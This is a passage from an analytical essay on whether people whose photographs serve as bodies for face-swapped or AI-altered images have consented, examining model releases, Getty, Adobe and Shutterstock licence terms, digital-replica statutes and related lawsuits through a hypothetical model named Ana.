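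She argues that editing doesn't normally break the connection. Victorian portrait studios removed freckles and slimmed waists, and phone filters can now alter a picture before the user takes it. The line between photographs and doctored images is too blurry to explain why only photographs would need consent. On this view, whoever makes pornography from Ana's photograph without her consent wrongs her, even if nobody can tell that she is in it.

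The main difficulty is that this kind of connection seems to cover too many cases. The photographer also helped cause the picture, but it isn't a picture of the photographer. Someone's handprint in wet paint might end up in a pornographic image, or an artist might take a skin colour from a single pixel of Ana's photograph. Benn accepts that the pixel may be too weak a link. She also notes that if the connection always holds, everyone whose picture helped train a generator might have an objection to any pornography it produces.

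She responds that the claim is stronger the more the image resembles the person, and she leaves open at what point the claim ends. But if its strength depends on resemblance, a critic can say that resemblance is what matters. The claim would then be weakest in the cases that the material connection was supposed to explain.

The criticism works well against claims over a pose skeleton or a training dataset, where little or nothing of Ana's photograph remains visible. It is less convincing for a face swap, because the composite may look exactly like Ana below the neck, even if no viewer can identify her. The audience is still looking at her body and using it for sexual purposes, which is a good reason to require her consent.

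Benn's argument is about pornography, though she thinks it can be extended to other images. Davis's complaint needs less theory, because she had planned and performed the video as part of her work and someone else used it to attract an audience. Her complaint would be valid even if no follower had recognised the seatbelt.

### How common is it?

The available figures don't show how many people have had their bodies reused. Jason Koebler of 404 Media said in Marketplace's *"AI pimping" accounts are exploding on social media* (2024) that there were too many of these accounts to track. Anand said that face-swap cases had risen by 500% within months, but Sternlicht's article gives no starting number. Takedown Piracy has had 130 million copyrighted videos removed from Google, but Rocket hasn't tracked how many of them had a new face on a performer's body.

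The Arizona complaint has the largest estimate. CreatorCore advertised that customers were creating more than 1,000 AI influencers a week, and the women's lawyers multiply this by 52 to get over 52,000 women and girls a year. That figure is right only if every AI influencer copies a different real person and the advertised rate is accurate and constant. Even then, it would mainly count people whose likenesses were copied, not people whose bodies appear under another face.

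Research on sexual deepfakes usually counts the people whose faces appear. *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (2024), for example, examines the targets of deepfakes on a site whose rules, though largely unenforced, allowed only well-established celebrities as targets. A target in this sense is the person whose face is used, not the performer whose body appears with it.

Benn cites a 2019 study by the security company Deeptrace, which found that 96% of deepfakes were pornographic and that 99% of those put women's faces on porn actors. If so, nearly every deepfake at that time reused a real person's body, but one performer's scene could be used in hundreds of videos. The share of deepfakes that reuse real bodies has probably fallen since then. Silverstein told MIT Technology Review that recognisable bodies of real performers have become less common in deepfakes over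 the past few years, as makers alter the bodies or generate new ones. His clients' cases can't show how much of that change is a real decline in reuse, because performers whose bodies have been altered beyond recognition have no reason to contact him.

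## What has a person agreed to by signing a model release?

Most of the people in those cases had no agreement with whoever reused their pictures. But Ana signed a model release, so the app maker can argue that it covers the app's use of her picture. Whether that argument succeeds depends on the release's wording, which lawyers mostly settled before face-swapping apps existed.

### A standard release, clause by clause

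The form in Dummies' *Model Release* dates from December 2008. In its opening grant, Ana lets the photographer license every picture and recording of her from the shoot. Buyers can use them in any media, including kinds "now known or to be invented", for any purpose "except pornographic or defamatory". In return, Ana receives "$1 or something else of value". Nobody has to tell her who bought the picture or why.

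The exception for pornography protects a source person more than the exception for defamation. If Ben puts his face on Ana's body in a pornographic scene, the release doesn't permit it, even if nobody recognises her. Defamation generally requires a false and damaging statement about someone the audience can identify, so a humiliating composite in which nobody recognises Ana probably doesn't defame her. The form has no exception for deceptive or political uses.

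In the one-sentence alteration clause, Ana agrees that buyers may combine the pictures with other images and that the pictures may be "cropped, altered or modified". She also accepts that buyers may falsely describe her as having an ethnicity other than her own.

The form also extends her permission to "Assigns", meaning anyone who gets rights from the photographer and anyone who gets a licence from one of those people. This covers the agency and the app maker. Ben gets his permission from the app maker, so he is one step beyond the people the definition clearly covers. He could argue that it covers everyone in the chain of licences, but the wording is unclear.

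The permission is "irrevocable, worldwide and perpetual" and binds Ana's heirs. She can't withdraw it, even if she changes career or dislikes a use, and she has no right to further payment or to be told what the picture earned.

In the waiver, Ana promises to make no further claim "for any reason" against the photographer or the Assigns. Read literally, this would stop her from suing even over uses that the grant excludes, such as pornography. A court might read the two clauses together and limit the waiver to permitted uses, but Ana would have to sue to find out.

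A 2024 copy of the release from Adobe, which runs the agency Adobe Stock, is broader. It allows "any and all use whatsoever" except pornographic or illegal use. The model gives up any right to inspect or approve the pictures or their uses, and specifically waives claims for defamation and for invasion of privacy or publicity. The waiver also protects sub-licensees, which strengthens Ben's position.

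### What agencies require from photographers

Ana could ask her photographer to add a line to the release forbidding anyone to replace her face. But Shutterstock's *Submitter Terms of Service* (2020), in force until September 2023, barred photographers from submitting releases with restrictions that were not in Shutterstock's own forms. Uniform releases let an agency sell millions of pictures on the same terms, but a model who wanted an extra limit had to give it up or keep her picture out of Shutterstock's collection.

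Shutterstock's terms required releases for a wider range of pictures. Photographers had to supply one if a picture contained an identifiable face, an "identifiable human figure" or another identifiable attribute. A picture of a tattooed back could therefore require a release even if the face was out of frame.

Shutterstock also promised not to knowingly license released pictures for pornographic, defamatory or deceptive contexts. The ban on deception goes further than the 2008 form, but Shutterstock made this promise to the photographer, in a contract Ana wasn't a party to. If Shutterstock removed her picture, licences it had already issued continued forever.

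Under guidance it updated in June 2026, Adobe allows contributors to use images of people as prompts for generative AI only if they have a signed model release for each person. They must upload the releases with the finished picture. Because the rule covers the image that goes into the tool, it seems to apply even when the person is unrecognisable in the result.

The rule would stop a contributor from using a stranger's Instagram photo. It would protect Ana less, because Adobe asks for a signed model release but doesn't say that the release must mention AI. A photographer with her 2008 form could upload that form and appear to comply, even though it doesn't settle whether she agreed to have her picture used as a template. The rule also doesn't cover customers who alter a picture after buying it, whose rights depend on the stock licence.

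### Getty's separate permission for biometric data

In March 2022, Getty Images (2022) announced an "Enhanced Model Release" that covers the use of pictures in developing AI. Getty developed the form with the Digital Media Licensing Association, a trade body, so that photographers could submit the same release to several agencies. Getty cited a series of lawsuits over biometric data and argued that developers should get permission for their intended use.

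Getty's new model release is more specific than the old one, but it permits more. According to Input's *Getty's new model contract finally factors in biometric data rights*, models agree that their images "may be altered and used to develop and improve machine learning algorithms". They also agree to the use of their biometric data for these purposes, "except for the purpose of unique identification". Vice's *You Can Now Sign Away Rights to Your Biometric Data* quotes a wider permission to license or use the data "for any purpose" that is not pornographic or defamatory.

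Frederic Jennings, a privacy lawyer, told Vice that this was "a pretty huge rights grab". He also saw an advantage in having the release name the right. In a state without a biometric privacy law, a model who crosses out that section leaves clear evidence that she refused permission, which she can't do with an old release because it doesn't mention AI.

A January 2022 rider to Getty Images' privacy policy allows the company to use a model's sensitive data to develop and train machine-learning systems if the model signed the version of the release that covers such data. The rider defines biometric data as personal data, derived from recordings, that represents someone's physical, physiological or behavioural features. It prohibits publicly identifying models by name or using their data for surveillance, but it allows Getty to use the data to develop facial-recognition tools.

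Depending on the privacy law that applies to her, a model may be able to withdraw consent for this data at any time by contacting Getty. Withdrawal doesn't make earlier collection, use or sharing unlawful, and it doesn't apply to data that she has allowed others to make public. Getty may still use the picture itself in every other way the release permits. It may also keep the original files for the whole copyright term, to prove authorship or deal with legal claims.

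Suppose Ana signed the enhanced form and later withdrew. Getty would have to stop using the measurements of her face, but it could keep licensing her photograph. The rider doesn't require anyone to retrain a model that has already learned from her data. Her withdrawal also doesn't cancel the permission to alter the picture, which is what an app maker would rely on to replace her face.

The line between a picture and biometric data is less clear for other kinds of template. A pose skeleton or a recording of Ana's gait arguably fits Getty's definition if someone can link it to her. The right to withdraw could therefore give her more control over a pose skeleton than over a photograph used directly, as in an ordinary face swap.

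### Does "may be altered" cover becoming a template?

The wording of the release alone gives the app maker a good argument. Replacing Ana's face alters her picture, and adding Ben's face combines it with another image. Photo editors were putting one person's head on another's body well before 2008, so the app maker can also argue that Ana could have foreseen this kind of edit.

Ana's best answer is that a template lets strangers make an unlimited number of pictures that neither she nor the agency has seen, while a customer who alters a picture for an advertisement usually ends up with one new picture or a small set. She can accept that buyers may edit her picture and still deny that she let an app maker turn her body into a reusable part of a product.

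A New York case may show how broadly courts will interpret permission to modify a picture. The law firm Loeb & Loeb's *When Does an AI Alteration Become a New Depiction?* (2026) describes a suit by the fashion model Francheska Pujols against the retailer Rainbow USA. Pujols had licensed photographs and videos from particular shoots and allowed certain changes to them. She alleges that Rainbow used AI to show her in poses, clothes and settings in which she had never been photographed, including at least one image that exposed undergarments she hadn't modelled.

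Pujols argues that permission to change an existing picture doesn't include permission to make a new depiction of her. Loeb & Loeb note that licences often let the buyer "edit," "modify" or "alter" pictures, but that few were drafted with AI in mind, which can create a new scene around a recognisable person. The case is at an early stage, so Pujols's account is still an allegation.

Even if Pujols wins, the ruling might not help Ana. Rainbow allegedly kept Pujols's face and changed her pose, clothes and surroundings. A face-swapping app replaces the face and keeps the rest, so its result looks more like an ordinary alteration. Pujols also argues that shoppers would think she still endorsed Rainbow, but people who see only Ben are unlikely to think Ana endorsed anything.

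Molly Tranchin, an influencer with about 400,000 followers, had been a paid ambassador for the underwear company EBY since May 2024, according to The Texas Lawbook. She says she delivered a tasteful video advertisement in October 2025, according to Hoodline's *Dallas Influencer Says Lingerie Brand's AI Edit Left Her Exposed* (2026). EBY allegedly posted a version in which AI had made her breasts visible through a sheer bra.

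Tranchin sued in federal court in California on 9 June 2026. As The Fashion Law's *What Happens When a Brand Uses AI to “Alter” Influencer Content?* (2026) explains, her agreement let EBY publish directly through her Instagram account, so her followers saw the altered video as if she had posted it. Her claims include breach of contract and violations of her right of publicity and California's law on sexual deepfakes. She wants damages and an order requiring EBY to delete every copy.

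EBY had permission to work with Tranchin's likeness and even to post in her name, so the dispute is over what that permission covered. Even under a broad release, Tranchin would have a strong objection to a nude edit, because most people who let a brand alter a video would not expect the brand to make them appear nude. Ordinary expectations would give less support to Ana's objection to a fully clothed composite.

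Some contracts set limits that are much easier to enforce. Law360's *Victoria's Secret Violated Deal For Instagram Ad, Model Says* describes a model whose contract allegedly let the company use less than 30% of her face in a perfume advertisement. She says it used her whole face and refused to pay more. That case can be decided without defining "alteration". A release could address templates just as directly, for example by forbidding buyers to replace the model's face with another person's.

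### Should courts read old releases narrowly?

*The Right of Publicity Can Save Actors from Deepfake Armageddon* (Preminger and Kugler, 2024) argues that a broad licence to use someone's likeness should not cover deepfakes unless the contract specifically mentions them. The paper is mainly about performers, whose contracts often grant rights in all media forever.

One argument starts from what performers thought they were selling. To someone signing a release before deepfakes, "likeness" meant photographs, video, a voice recording or perhaps an impersonation, and the technology limited what a company could do with footage it already had. Now the company can generate a new performance, which may replace paid work or show the performer endorsing something she opposes. The same wording therefore covers far more than she could have had in mind when she agreed on a price.

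Preminger and Kugler point out that courts already refuse to infer some rights from general language. A company usually needs express permission to pass publicity rights to someone else, and a licence isn't exclusive unless it clearly provides for that. In *Brinkley v. Casablancas* (1981), a New York court distinguished a model's approval of a poster project from consent to distribute the resulting pictures. Judges could treat deepfakes the same way without new legislation.

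Preminger and Kugler propose that the parties negotiate a deepfake clause separately, much as actors negotiate a rider for nude scenes. Permission would cover one use unless the contract described others, and even an unlimited grant would expire after a set period. They suggest modeling that period on California's seven-year limit on personal service contracts. They would allow small edits that follow from an agreed use, such as matching an actor's lips to dubbed dialogue.

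Preminger and Kugler acknowledge that the case law gives companies a good deal of support. In *Neal v. Electronic Arts*, the court held that a football player's broad grant of rights in his picture and likeness covered his depiction in a video game. In *Krupnick v. NBC Universal*, a New York court enforced a waiver of claims such as libel and invasion of privacy. *Delaney v. Newsday* extended a broad release to people acting with the licensee's permission, which would help an app maker several steps removed from Ana.

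There are also good reasons to hold people to what they signed. A photographer, an agency and a customer can all read a release, but they can't know what uses the model imagined when signing it. If a release covered less whenever technology improved, customers who paid for lasting rights could lose them without having done anything wrong. Ana also agreed to "any purpose" and to media "to be invented". On this view, she was paid partly to accept the risk of unexpected uses, and a court that reads the release narrowly relieves her of some of that risk while letting her keep the full payment.

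The phrase about future media most naturally covers new ways to show a picture, like the DVD in Silverstein's example, and doesn't clearly cover new ways to change who is in it. The point about payment holds only if there was a real bargain, but Ana may have received one dollar for a form she couldn't amend.

Professional models may have even less say. For *Fashion's Data Doubles*, Mateescu, West and Pinto (2025) interviewed 21 models and found that many don't see their contracts with clients, because agencies review and sign them on the models' behalf. Some felt pressure to give up rights in their likeness "in perpetuity". The interviews can't show how common this is across the industry, but they weaken the assumption that a signature reflects a considered choice.

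Reading a release narrowly makes most sense when the release is old and the new use creates something very different from the original shoot. It makes less sense for a release signed in 2026, when face-swapping apps are familiar and both sides could have mentioned them. For now, a cautious lawyer would still expect a court to start with the release's broad wording.

It is also unclear how much Preminger and Kugler's rule would help Ana. They define a digital replica as a representation altered so that it falsely appears to be an authentic record of what a person did, and Ben's composite could fit that definition. But most of their reasons for the rule concern the person whose likeness a company recreates. They describe a studio that could hire a cheap extra and then put a more expensive actor's face and voice on the performance, but they don't discuss what the extra, who is in Ana's position,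 would have to agree to.

### Statutes on digital-replica contracts

Several US states have made it harder to acquire digital-replica rights through vague contract terms. California's AB 2602 added section 927 to the state's Labor Code. The section covers contracts for "personal or professional services" and can make a clause unenforceable for new digital-replica performances recorded on or after 1 January 2025, even if the contract is older (Public.Law, *Labor Code section 927*).

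A clause is unenforceable only if it allows a replica to replace work the person would otherwise have done in person, it lacks a "reasonably specific description" of the intended uses, and the person had no qualifying representation from a lawyer or a union. A missing description doesn't invalidate the clause if the uses fit the contract and the fundamental character of the original recording.

Cozen O'Connor's *New California AI Laws Protect Against Unauthorized Use of AI Replicas* explains that a lawyer representing the person must have negotiated the replica rights, and that the commercial terms must be clear and conspicuous in a document the person signed or initialled. A union contract also meets the representation requirement if it explicitly addresses digital replicas.

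New York's equivalent, section 5-302 of its General Obligations Law, also took effect on 1 January 2025 and has nearly the same conditions, but it defines a replica differently. In California, a replica must be "readily identifiable" as the person's voice or visual likeness, according to Entertainment Partners' *California Protects Against Unauthorized Digital Replicas* (2025). In New York, it must resemble the person so closely that a layperson couldn't readily tell it from the real voice or likeness, according to FindLaw's *New York Consolidated Laws, General Obligations Law*.

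Applied to a one-off stock shoot, with Ben's face replacing Ana's, the conditions come out as follows.

| What California and New York require | Ana's stock release |
|---|---|
| A contract for personal or professional services | Arguable: she posed for payment, but a release mainly grants rights in pictures |
| A new performance by a digital replica of her | Probably not, because viewers see Ben |
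| The replica replaces work she would have done in person | Unlikely, because the app maker wouldn't have hired her to pose for every user |
| No reasonably specific description of the uses | Probably met: "altered or modified" describes no particular use |
| No qualifying lawyer or union | Usually met for a one-off shoot |

Ana has the kind of weak contract these laws were meant to address, but the composite probably isn't a replica they cover. Her case would be much stronger if a company kept her face and used AI to place her in a new catalogue without another shoot. Illinois passed a similar law in 2024, as Preminger and Kugler note, and it also concerns replicas that replace in-person work.

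If a court struck out the replica clause under these laws, the company could no longer use it as proof of Ana's consent. New York's section would leave the rest of the contract in place. Ana would also still need another law that entitles her to sue, such as a right of publicity.

New York's Fashion Workers Act, in force since 2025, could fit template reuse better. It requires a model's written consent to the creation and use of her digital replica, and that consent must cover the scope, purpose, pay and duration. Its definition covers AI-enhanced representations of a model's face, body or voice that substantially replicate or replace her appearance or performance. Routine retouching is exempt, a distinction that the law firm Day Pitney highlights for brands in *AI Replicas Put Fashion Brands at Risk* (2026).

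Ana has an argument under the Act that she lacks under the other two laws, because the Act refers to the body and to replacing a model's appearance. A face swap leaves her body visible and replaces part of her appearance, which goes well beyond colour correction. The app maker could answer that the result represents Ben, and that it neither managed nor hired Ana but licensed her picture later from an agency. The Act may therefore cover a New York photographer who hires Ana for a stock shoot and then makes the replica, but her claim against the app maker is uncertain.

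### People paid for their digital doubles

Some people sell the right to copy their likeness on much clearer terms than Ana's. Preminger and Kugler describe how the actor Bruce Willis let the company Deepcake create his "digital twin" for a Russian telecommunications advertisement. The agreement covered only that advertisement, and Willis praised the result. He was famous enough to negotiate, and the company needed his recognisable face.

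In March 2025 the clothing retailer H&M announced AI replicas of real models for its marketing, including one of Yar Aguer. Its promotional picture advertised the advantage of being "in New York and Tokyo on the same day". The Interline, a fashion technology publication, reports that the agreements promised models control over their replicas and the ability to take them to other companies. As far as The Interline knows, nobody has tested those promises. It also found that Google's AI mode described nonexistent lawsuits over the agreements.

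A model gains little from controlling her avatar if nobody books it. Mateescu and colleagues found that most of the models they interviewed who had avatars couldn't use them for their own benefit. These models described unclear ownership, low pay or a lack of bookings. Casting calls for body scans also offered very low rates. One model got work with major brands through her avatar, but she had a contract with a high-profile agency and a trusted friendship with her agent, advantages that a newcomer is unlikely to have.

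Models can have doubts about digital replicas of themselves before agreeing to them. *AI is reshaping the modeling industry* (Wong, 2025) describes Hannah James, a 25-year-old model who feared that replicas would make her job obsolete. She also wanted to earn money from the technology before it was too late, and partnered with a startup building a platform to license them. If models expect others to accept replicas, they may lose work by refusing, without slowing the change.

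Brands now ask for rights that go further than a digital twin. Reuters interviewed 15 modelling agency directors and reviewed more than a dozen confidential photo-shoot contracts for a report that the Nagaland Post republished as *Fashion's AI era* (2026). The contracts, from brands including Diesel, Calvin Klein and L'Oréal, set terms for AI alterations and future uses of the pictures. Requests across the contracts included the right to replace a model's face with another, to make a digital clone without paying her more, and to train AI on images of her body.

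The contracts were unsigned, so they show what brands wanted, not what models accepted. But the face-swap clause describes template reuse directly. Brands would have less reason to ask for this right if they were sure that permission to alter a picture already covered it, although careful lawyers often spell out rights their clients already have. Some contracts were worded broadly enough to let a brand use AI however it wanted, which would bring back the uncertainty of the old releases.

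A model can refuse an explicit clause or charge for agreeing to it, but her bargaining position is getting worse. Retail pictures of AI-generated models can cost at least 90% less than a shoot, and agencies told Reuters that bookings were falling. Adot Gak, a London-based model who has worked for Balmain and H&M, expects fewer jobs within a year, especially in online retail, which Gak called models' "bread and butter". One model whom Mateescu and colleagues interviewed had already found that the more she spoke up, the less work she got.

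## What does a stock licence let the buyer do with the picture?

The app maker also needs a stock licence, which can allow less than Ana's release does. A customer who buys the picture from Adobe Stock gets only the uses listed in the customer terms, even if Ana signed Adobe's broad 2024 release. Any other use breaks the customer's contract with the agency, even if Ana agreed to it.

Agencies divide pictures into creative and editorial. Creative pictures are for advertising and other commercial work and usually come with model releases. Editorial pictures illustrate news and usually have no release. Agencies often sell creative pictures "royalty-free", which means the customer pays once and can keep using the picture. A rights-managed licence covers only a particular use, place and period.

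### Comparing the terms

Getty Images (2026) updated its licence in April, and Adobe (2026) updated its Adobe Stock terms in January. Shutterstock's *Terms of Service* took effect in May 2022 and were still current in April 2024. Those terms still apply to pictures that customers paid for while they were in force (Shutterstock, *View our current license terms*, 2022). Getty and Shutterstock had planned to merge, but Getty abandoned the deal after a regulatory hurdle in the United Kingdom (Ray, *Getty Images Pulls Plug on $3.7 Billion Shutterstock Merger*, 2026). Customers therefore still have to check each agency's terms separately.

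The table also includes Unsplash, a free picture library, and the Creative Commons Attribution licence (CC BY), a standard licence photographers can attach to their own work. The first three rows describe creative pictures.

| Licence | Altering the picture | AI | Templates | Pornographic use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getty Images | Allowed | Barred without a further licence, except for sorting and permitted editing | Barred without a further licence | Barred |
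| Adobe Stock | Allowed | No creating, training, testing or improving AI systems | Barred under Standard and Enhanced licences, allowed under Extended | Barred |
| Shutterstock (2022 terms) | Allowed | No specific rule | Allowed under Enhanced licences, with a limit for video | Barred |
| Unsplash | Allowed | Restricted | No building of a competing picture service | Depends on the rights of the person pictured |
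| CC BY | Allowed with credit | No specific rule | Allowed with credit | Depends on the rights of the person pictured |

The free licences give an app maker much less assurance about Ana. Unsplash's *Releases and trademarks* explains that recognisable people can object to commercial use of their likeness. Contributors agree that their pictures have model releases, but Unsplash can't monitor every upload and makes no guarantee about the scope of permission. Another help page, Santos's *What do you mean by "compiling images"*, adds limits on machine learning and AI. These newer limits don't undo the public domain dedications that contributors made when Unsplash used Creative Commons tools. Creative Commons wanted to protect those pictures.

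A Creative Commons licence gives permission under copyright. Version 4.0 expressly excludes publicity, privacy and similar rights, so a photographer who posts a picture of Ana under CC BY does not give the app maker Ana's permission. But anyone who grants a version 4.0 licence also agrees not to assert their own publicity rights, as far as that is necessary for others to use the work under the licence. Ana could therefore give up more by posting a self-portrait under CC BY than if a friend posted a photograph of her.

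### The gap between training use and input use

Getty Images bans using its pictures for "any machine learning and/or artificial intelligence purposes", but allows AI for "any permitted editing" of creative pictures. A customer can therefore give Ana's picture to an already trained model to guide an edit, but can't use it to train a model.

Adobe's stock terms ban using pictures to create, train, test or improve AI systems, but have no specific rule about using them as input to an AI generator. The terms let customers modify pictures, which suggests that using them as input is allowed if the result follows the other rules. Adobe's *Stock Additional Terms* (2023) already had the same wording.

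Both agencies also ban using their pictures with technology designed to identify people. An app that used face recognition to find the template most similar to Ben's selfie could break that rule, even if it never trained a model.

Customers have had trouble working out what Adobe allows. In the forum thread *Legal security when using reference images structure and style*, one contributor wrote in May 2024 that the licence ruled out any AI purpose. Another said they wouldn't worry about using a stock picture as a reference if the final image followed the licence.

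In *Can I manipulate adobe stock images with other AI tools?* (2025), a buyer wanted to "cast" actors from stock pictures in an AI storyboard and turn it into a television commercial. One volunteer recommended reading the licence and another suggested an extended licence for network television, but neither said whether the AI step was allowed. Replies in *Using other AI platforms to generate video from Adobe Stock images* treated turning a picture into a video as ordinary modification. These volunteers can't settle what the contract means, but their answers show how easily a customer could misread it.

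Using a picture as input can also become training use if the tool keeps what customers upload. Getty Images counts uploading a picture to "a third-party AI tool that acquires rights" as a possible form of training. If the tool uses the picture for its own purposes, or announces that it will, the customer immediately loses the right to use it there. Getty can then require the customer to remove the picture from the platform, but removal wouldn't undo any training already done.

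Adobe has no matching clause that ends the licence automatically, but it prohibits customers from letting others use its pictures to improve AI, even indirectly. An advertiser who wants only one edit could therefore break either licence by using a tool that trains on uploads.

A customer who gets permission from Getty for an AI use still can't assume that Ana agreed to it. Getty Images expressly declines to promise that the people in its pictures with model releases consented to machine learning, AI or identification uses. Getty's enhanced release can cover some of these uses, but many older pictures were released under older forms. Companies can collect such consent in advance. Wolff describes one, vAIsual, that created content with broad biometric releases and set up a marketplace for AI datasets.

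### Ana's picture in three uses

Suppose Ana's photograph is a creative picture and she signed an ordinary release. An advertiser might use AI to replace her face with a consenting employee's for one advertisement. An app maker might offer the same photograph as a template to thousands of users, and Ben might use it to make a sexual composite.

| Licence | One edited advertisement | App template | Sexual composite |
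|---|---|---|---|
| Getty Images | Probably allowed | Needs a further licence | Barred if pornographic |
| Adobe Stock | Probably allowed | Barred under Standard; arguable under Extended | Barred |
| Shutterstock (2022 terms) | Probably allowed if not offensive or deceptive | Arguable under Enhanced | Barred |
| Unsplash | Doubtful because of the AI limits; Ana's release may be missing | Doubtful for the same reasons | No assurance that Ana consented |
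| CC BY | Copyright permission only | Copyright permission only | Copyright permission only |

The advertisement is the easiest use to defend, because replacing a face is a familiar edit. A critic could still argue that generating a different person goes beyond editing, much as Pujols argues about the changes to her pictures.

If an advertisement deals with something unflattering or unduly controversial, such as a sexually transmitted disease, Getty Images requires a notice that the picture is illustrative and the person is a model. Adobe prohibits uses that a reasonable person could consider offensive, including any that imply a physical or mental impairment. Shutterstock bars customers from portraying a model as ill or using the picture to promote tobacco, a dating service or a political party.

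#### The app template

Among other restrictions, Getty Images prohibits customers with an ordinary licence from using a picture in electronic templates for resale or distribution unless they buy further rights. Its examples are designs for websites, business cards and greeting cards, so an app maker might argue that the ban doesn't cover face-swap templates.

That argument wouldn't get around Getty's separate ban on "on-demand" products, in which someone other than Getty's customer selects a picture to customise a product, such as a phone wallpaper. Ben does much the same thing when he picks Ana's picture from the app and adds his face. Getty also limits most royalty-free pictures to ten users, all from the same company, though the app maker could answer that only its own staff handle the original file.

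The app maker has a better case under Adobe's Extended licence, which allows customers to put pictures in templates for sale or distribution, provided users can access the picture only as part of the template. Adobe's examples are web designs, presentations and cards, where a user would normally change the words around Ana rather than her image. But the permission isn't limited to templates of that kind.

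Even so, the app maker would have to control what users publish. A composite showing Ana's body at a political rally could breach Adobe's ban on implied political endorsements. Ben never agreed to Adobe's terms, so the app maker would need to put similar limits in its own terms and enforce them.

Adobe's full terms prohibit templates under a Standard licence, whether or not the picture provides the main value. Its plain-language licence page rules out templates for resale when the picture provides the main value, so a buyer who reads only that page could underestimate the restriction. The page does direct readers to the full terms.

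Shutterstock also allows pictures in digital templates under its Enhanced licence, but it prohibits customers from displaying its content as a "gallery" that others can search and select from. A face-swap app with a searchable menu of models might count as such a gallery. For video templates, the Enhanced licence allows at most 1,000 licences to digital templates for resale. A popular dance clip could exceed that limit if each user's access counts as a licence.

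#### The sexual composite

All three agencies prohibit pornographic use of their pictures. The prohibition covers use of the picture itself, so it applies even if nobody can recognise Ana. In this respect, the licence can protect her better than a rule that covers only recognisable people.

A sexualised picture that isn't pornographic is harder to classify. The Adobe and Shutterstock terms ban offensive uses, and those bans would probably cover a humiliating picture of Ana's body in underwear. Getty Images may require only a notice that the person is a model, if the use is otherwise lawful and doesn't defame anyone or promote hatred.

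#### Editorial pictures

The agencies restrict changes to editorial pictures much more strictly. Getty Images and Adobe allow little beyond cropping and technical corrections, and Shutterstock prohibits edits that change the context of what the picture shows. A paparazzi photograph such as the one of Lena Dunham would normally be editorial. Whoever put Miley Cyrus's face on it would have broken these terms, assuming they had bought a licence.

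As a result, a person who never signed a release may be better protected against alteration than Ana is. The agencies restrict alteration mainly to keep editorial pictures accurate, but this also protects the people in them from having their faces replaced.

### The agencies' own AI tools

Stock agencies themselves now sell the use of pictures as inputs to AI generation. Getty Images' *Keep up‑to‑date on our latest generative AI features* describes a feature, available since August 2024, that lets customers apply the colours or composition of a licensed picture to a generated one. This can carry over Ana's pose and the layout of the scene, though not necessarily her body.

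Another tool, Refine, comes closer to template reuse because it offers inpainting, which lets a customer mark part of a picture and replace it using a text prompt. Getty made the tool available for pictures in its creative library in September 2024. Unless Getty blocks edits to faces, a customer could mark Ana's face and ask for a different one.

In June 2026, Shutterstock launched a platform with "content reference" and "first frame reference", which let customers use existing pictures to guide AI outputs (Shutterstock, 2026). Shutterstock tells contributors on its help page that an edited version goes only to the customer who downloads it and doesn't join the library, so other customers can't license it. Contributors earn royalties when customers edit and license their pictures, but contributors are usually photographers. Ana would get a share only if she had a separate agreement with her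 photographer.

Adobe's image generator, Firefly, offers more than a million Adobe Stock pictures as starting points or references. The examples on Adobe's help page are patterns, lights, textures and landscapes, which raise fewer concerns than pictures of people. Firefly relies on users to have the necessary rights to other people's pictures. A reply to MF90 (2024), in *Firefly reference images (structure and style)*, quotes a notice that states this requirement. The stock video site Pond5's terms for its AI video service address publicity and privacy violations separately from the ban on using outputs to train other systems.

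These tools make it harder for an agency to argue that giving a picture to a finished AI model is outside normal licensing. But whether Ana agreed to that use still depends on her release.

### Who pays if Ana sues?

Stock licences often come with a warranty from the agency that the picture won't violate anyone's publicity rights, and an indemnity, which is a promise to cover certain legal costs and damages. If Ana sues the advertiser for using her likeness without permission in an edited picture, neither is likely to help the advertiser.

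Getty Images' warranty on publicity rights covers royalty-free creative pictures only in the form Getty delivered them. For rights-managed pictures, Getty must also have told the customer that it has a release. Getty doesn't indemnify customers for losses caused by their changes to a picture or by the context in which they use it. Replacing Ana's face is a change, so the advertiser would probably have to defend itself.

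Adobe's indemnity excludes claims arising from any modification, even one made with Adobe's own products, and from any combination with other material. A face swap usually involves both. Where the indemnity applies, it covers at most $10,000 per stock picture.

Shutterstock's 2022 terms cover customers against legal claims only over the original, unaltered picture, up to $10,000 for a Standard image licence and $250,000 for an Enhanced one. Shutterstock also warns that a modified picture may need further clearance, which the customer must get. A customer can therefore have permission to alter Ana's picture but no cover if the alteration leads to a lawsuit.

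Buyers may also have to cover the stock agency's losses. Getty Images' customers promise to do so if they break the licence or fail to get a required release. Adobe's customers promise to cover claims arising from their use of a picture, except for claims that Adobe has agreed to cover. If Ana sued both Adobe and the app maker, Adobe could try to recover its costs from the app maker.

This arrangement makes sense because the agency doesn't choose the edit and may never see it. But the customer may never have seen Ana's release, so each company depends on information the other has.

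Getty Images takes on more of the risk when customers use its own generator. It treats the result as unaltered from what it delivered, however many times the customer regenerates it, and its indemnity can apply even if the customer uploaded a reference picture. Getty advertises similar legal protection for AI edits to pictures from its library. An advertiser might therefore be covered for changing Ana's picture with Getty's tool but not for making the same change with another tool.

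But Getty Images won't cover a claim caused by an input that contains a real person's likeness if the customer had no right to use it. If the advertiser uploaded an employee's photograph without permission, it couldn't rely on the indemnity for the employee's claim. Ana's claim would be harder to decide, because the advertiser got her picture from Getty and would say that the licence gave it the right to use her likeness.

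Adobe is more cautious and excludes claims that the customer's picture would have caused on its own, even when the AI output qualifies for its indemnity. Shutterstock advertises an indemnity for AI-generated content "backed by human review". A reviewer could reject an obviously sexual composite, but couldn't tell what Ana had signed by looking at an ordinary one.

### Can Ana enforce the licence?

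The licence is a contract between the agency and the app maker. If the app maker breaks it, the agency can end the licence or bring a claim. The photographer may also have a copyright claim if the use goes beyond what the licence permits. Ana is usually neither a party to the contract nor the owner of the copyright.

A person in a stock picture could try to argue that the licence was partly for their benefit. Shutterstock's rule against offensive portrayals refers directly to the people in its pictures, and Adobe prohibits customers from infringing the rights of people in its own. But the agencies also have a commercial motive, since they don't want the people pictured to sue them.

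New York law governs Getty Images' licence and Shutterstock's terms for customers in the United States and several other countries. Under that law, an outsider can generally enforce a contract only if she shows that the parties intended it to benefit her. Under Shutterstock's terms, "no benefits, rights, duties, or obligations" are intended for third parties, which probably defeats Ana's argument. Getty's licence has no such statement, so her argument there is slightly stronger. But its indemnity lists Getty's companies, staff and content suppliers among those it protects, and doesn't list models.

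Another problem with Adobe's clause about the rights of people in its pictures is that it prohibits violations of rights Ana already has, so she would first have to establish one of those rights under another law. If she could, she would have less need for the licence.

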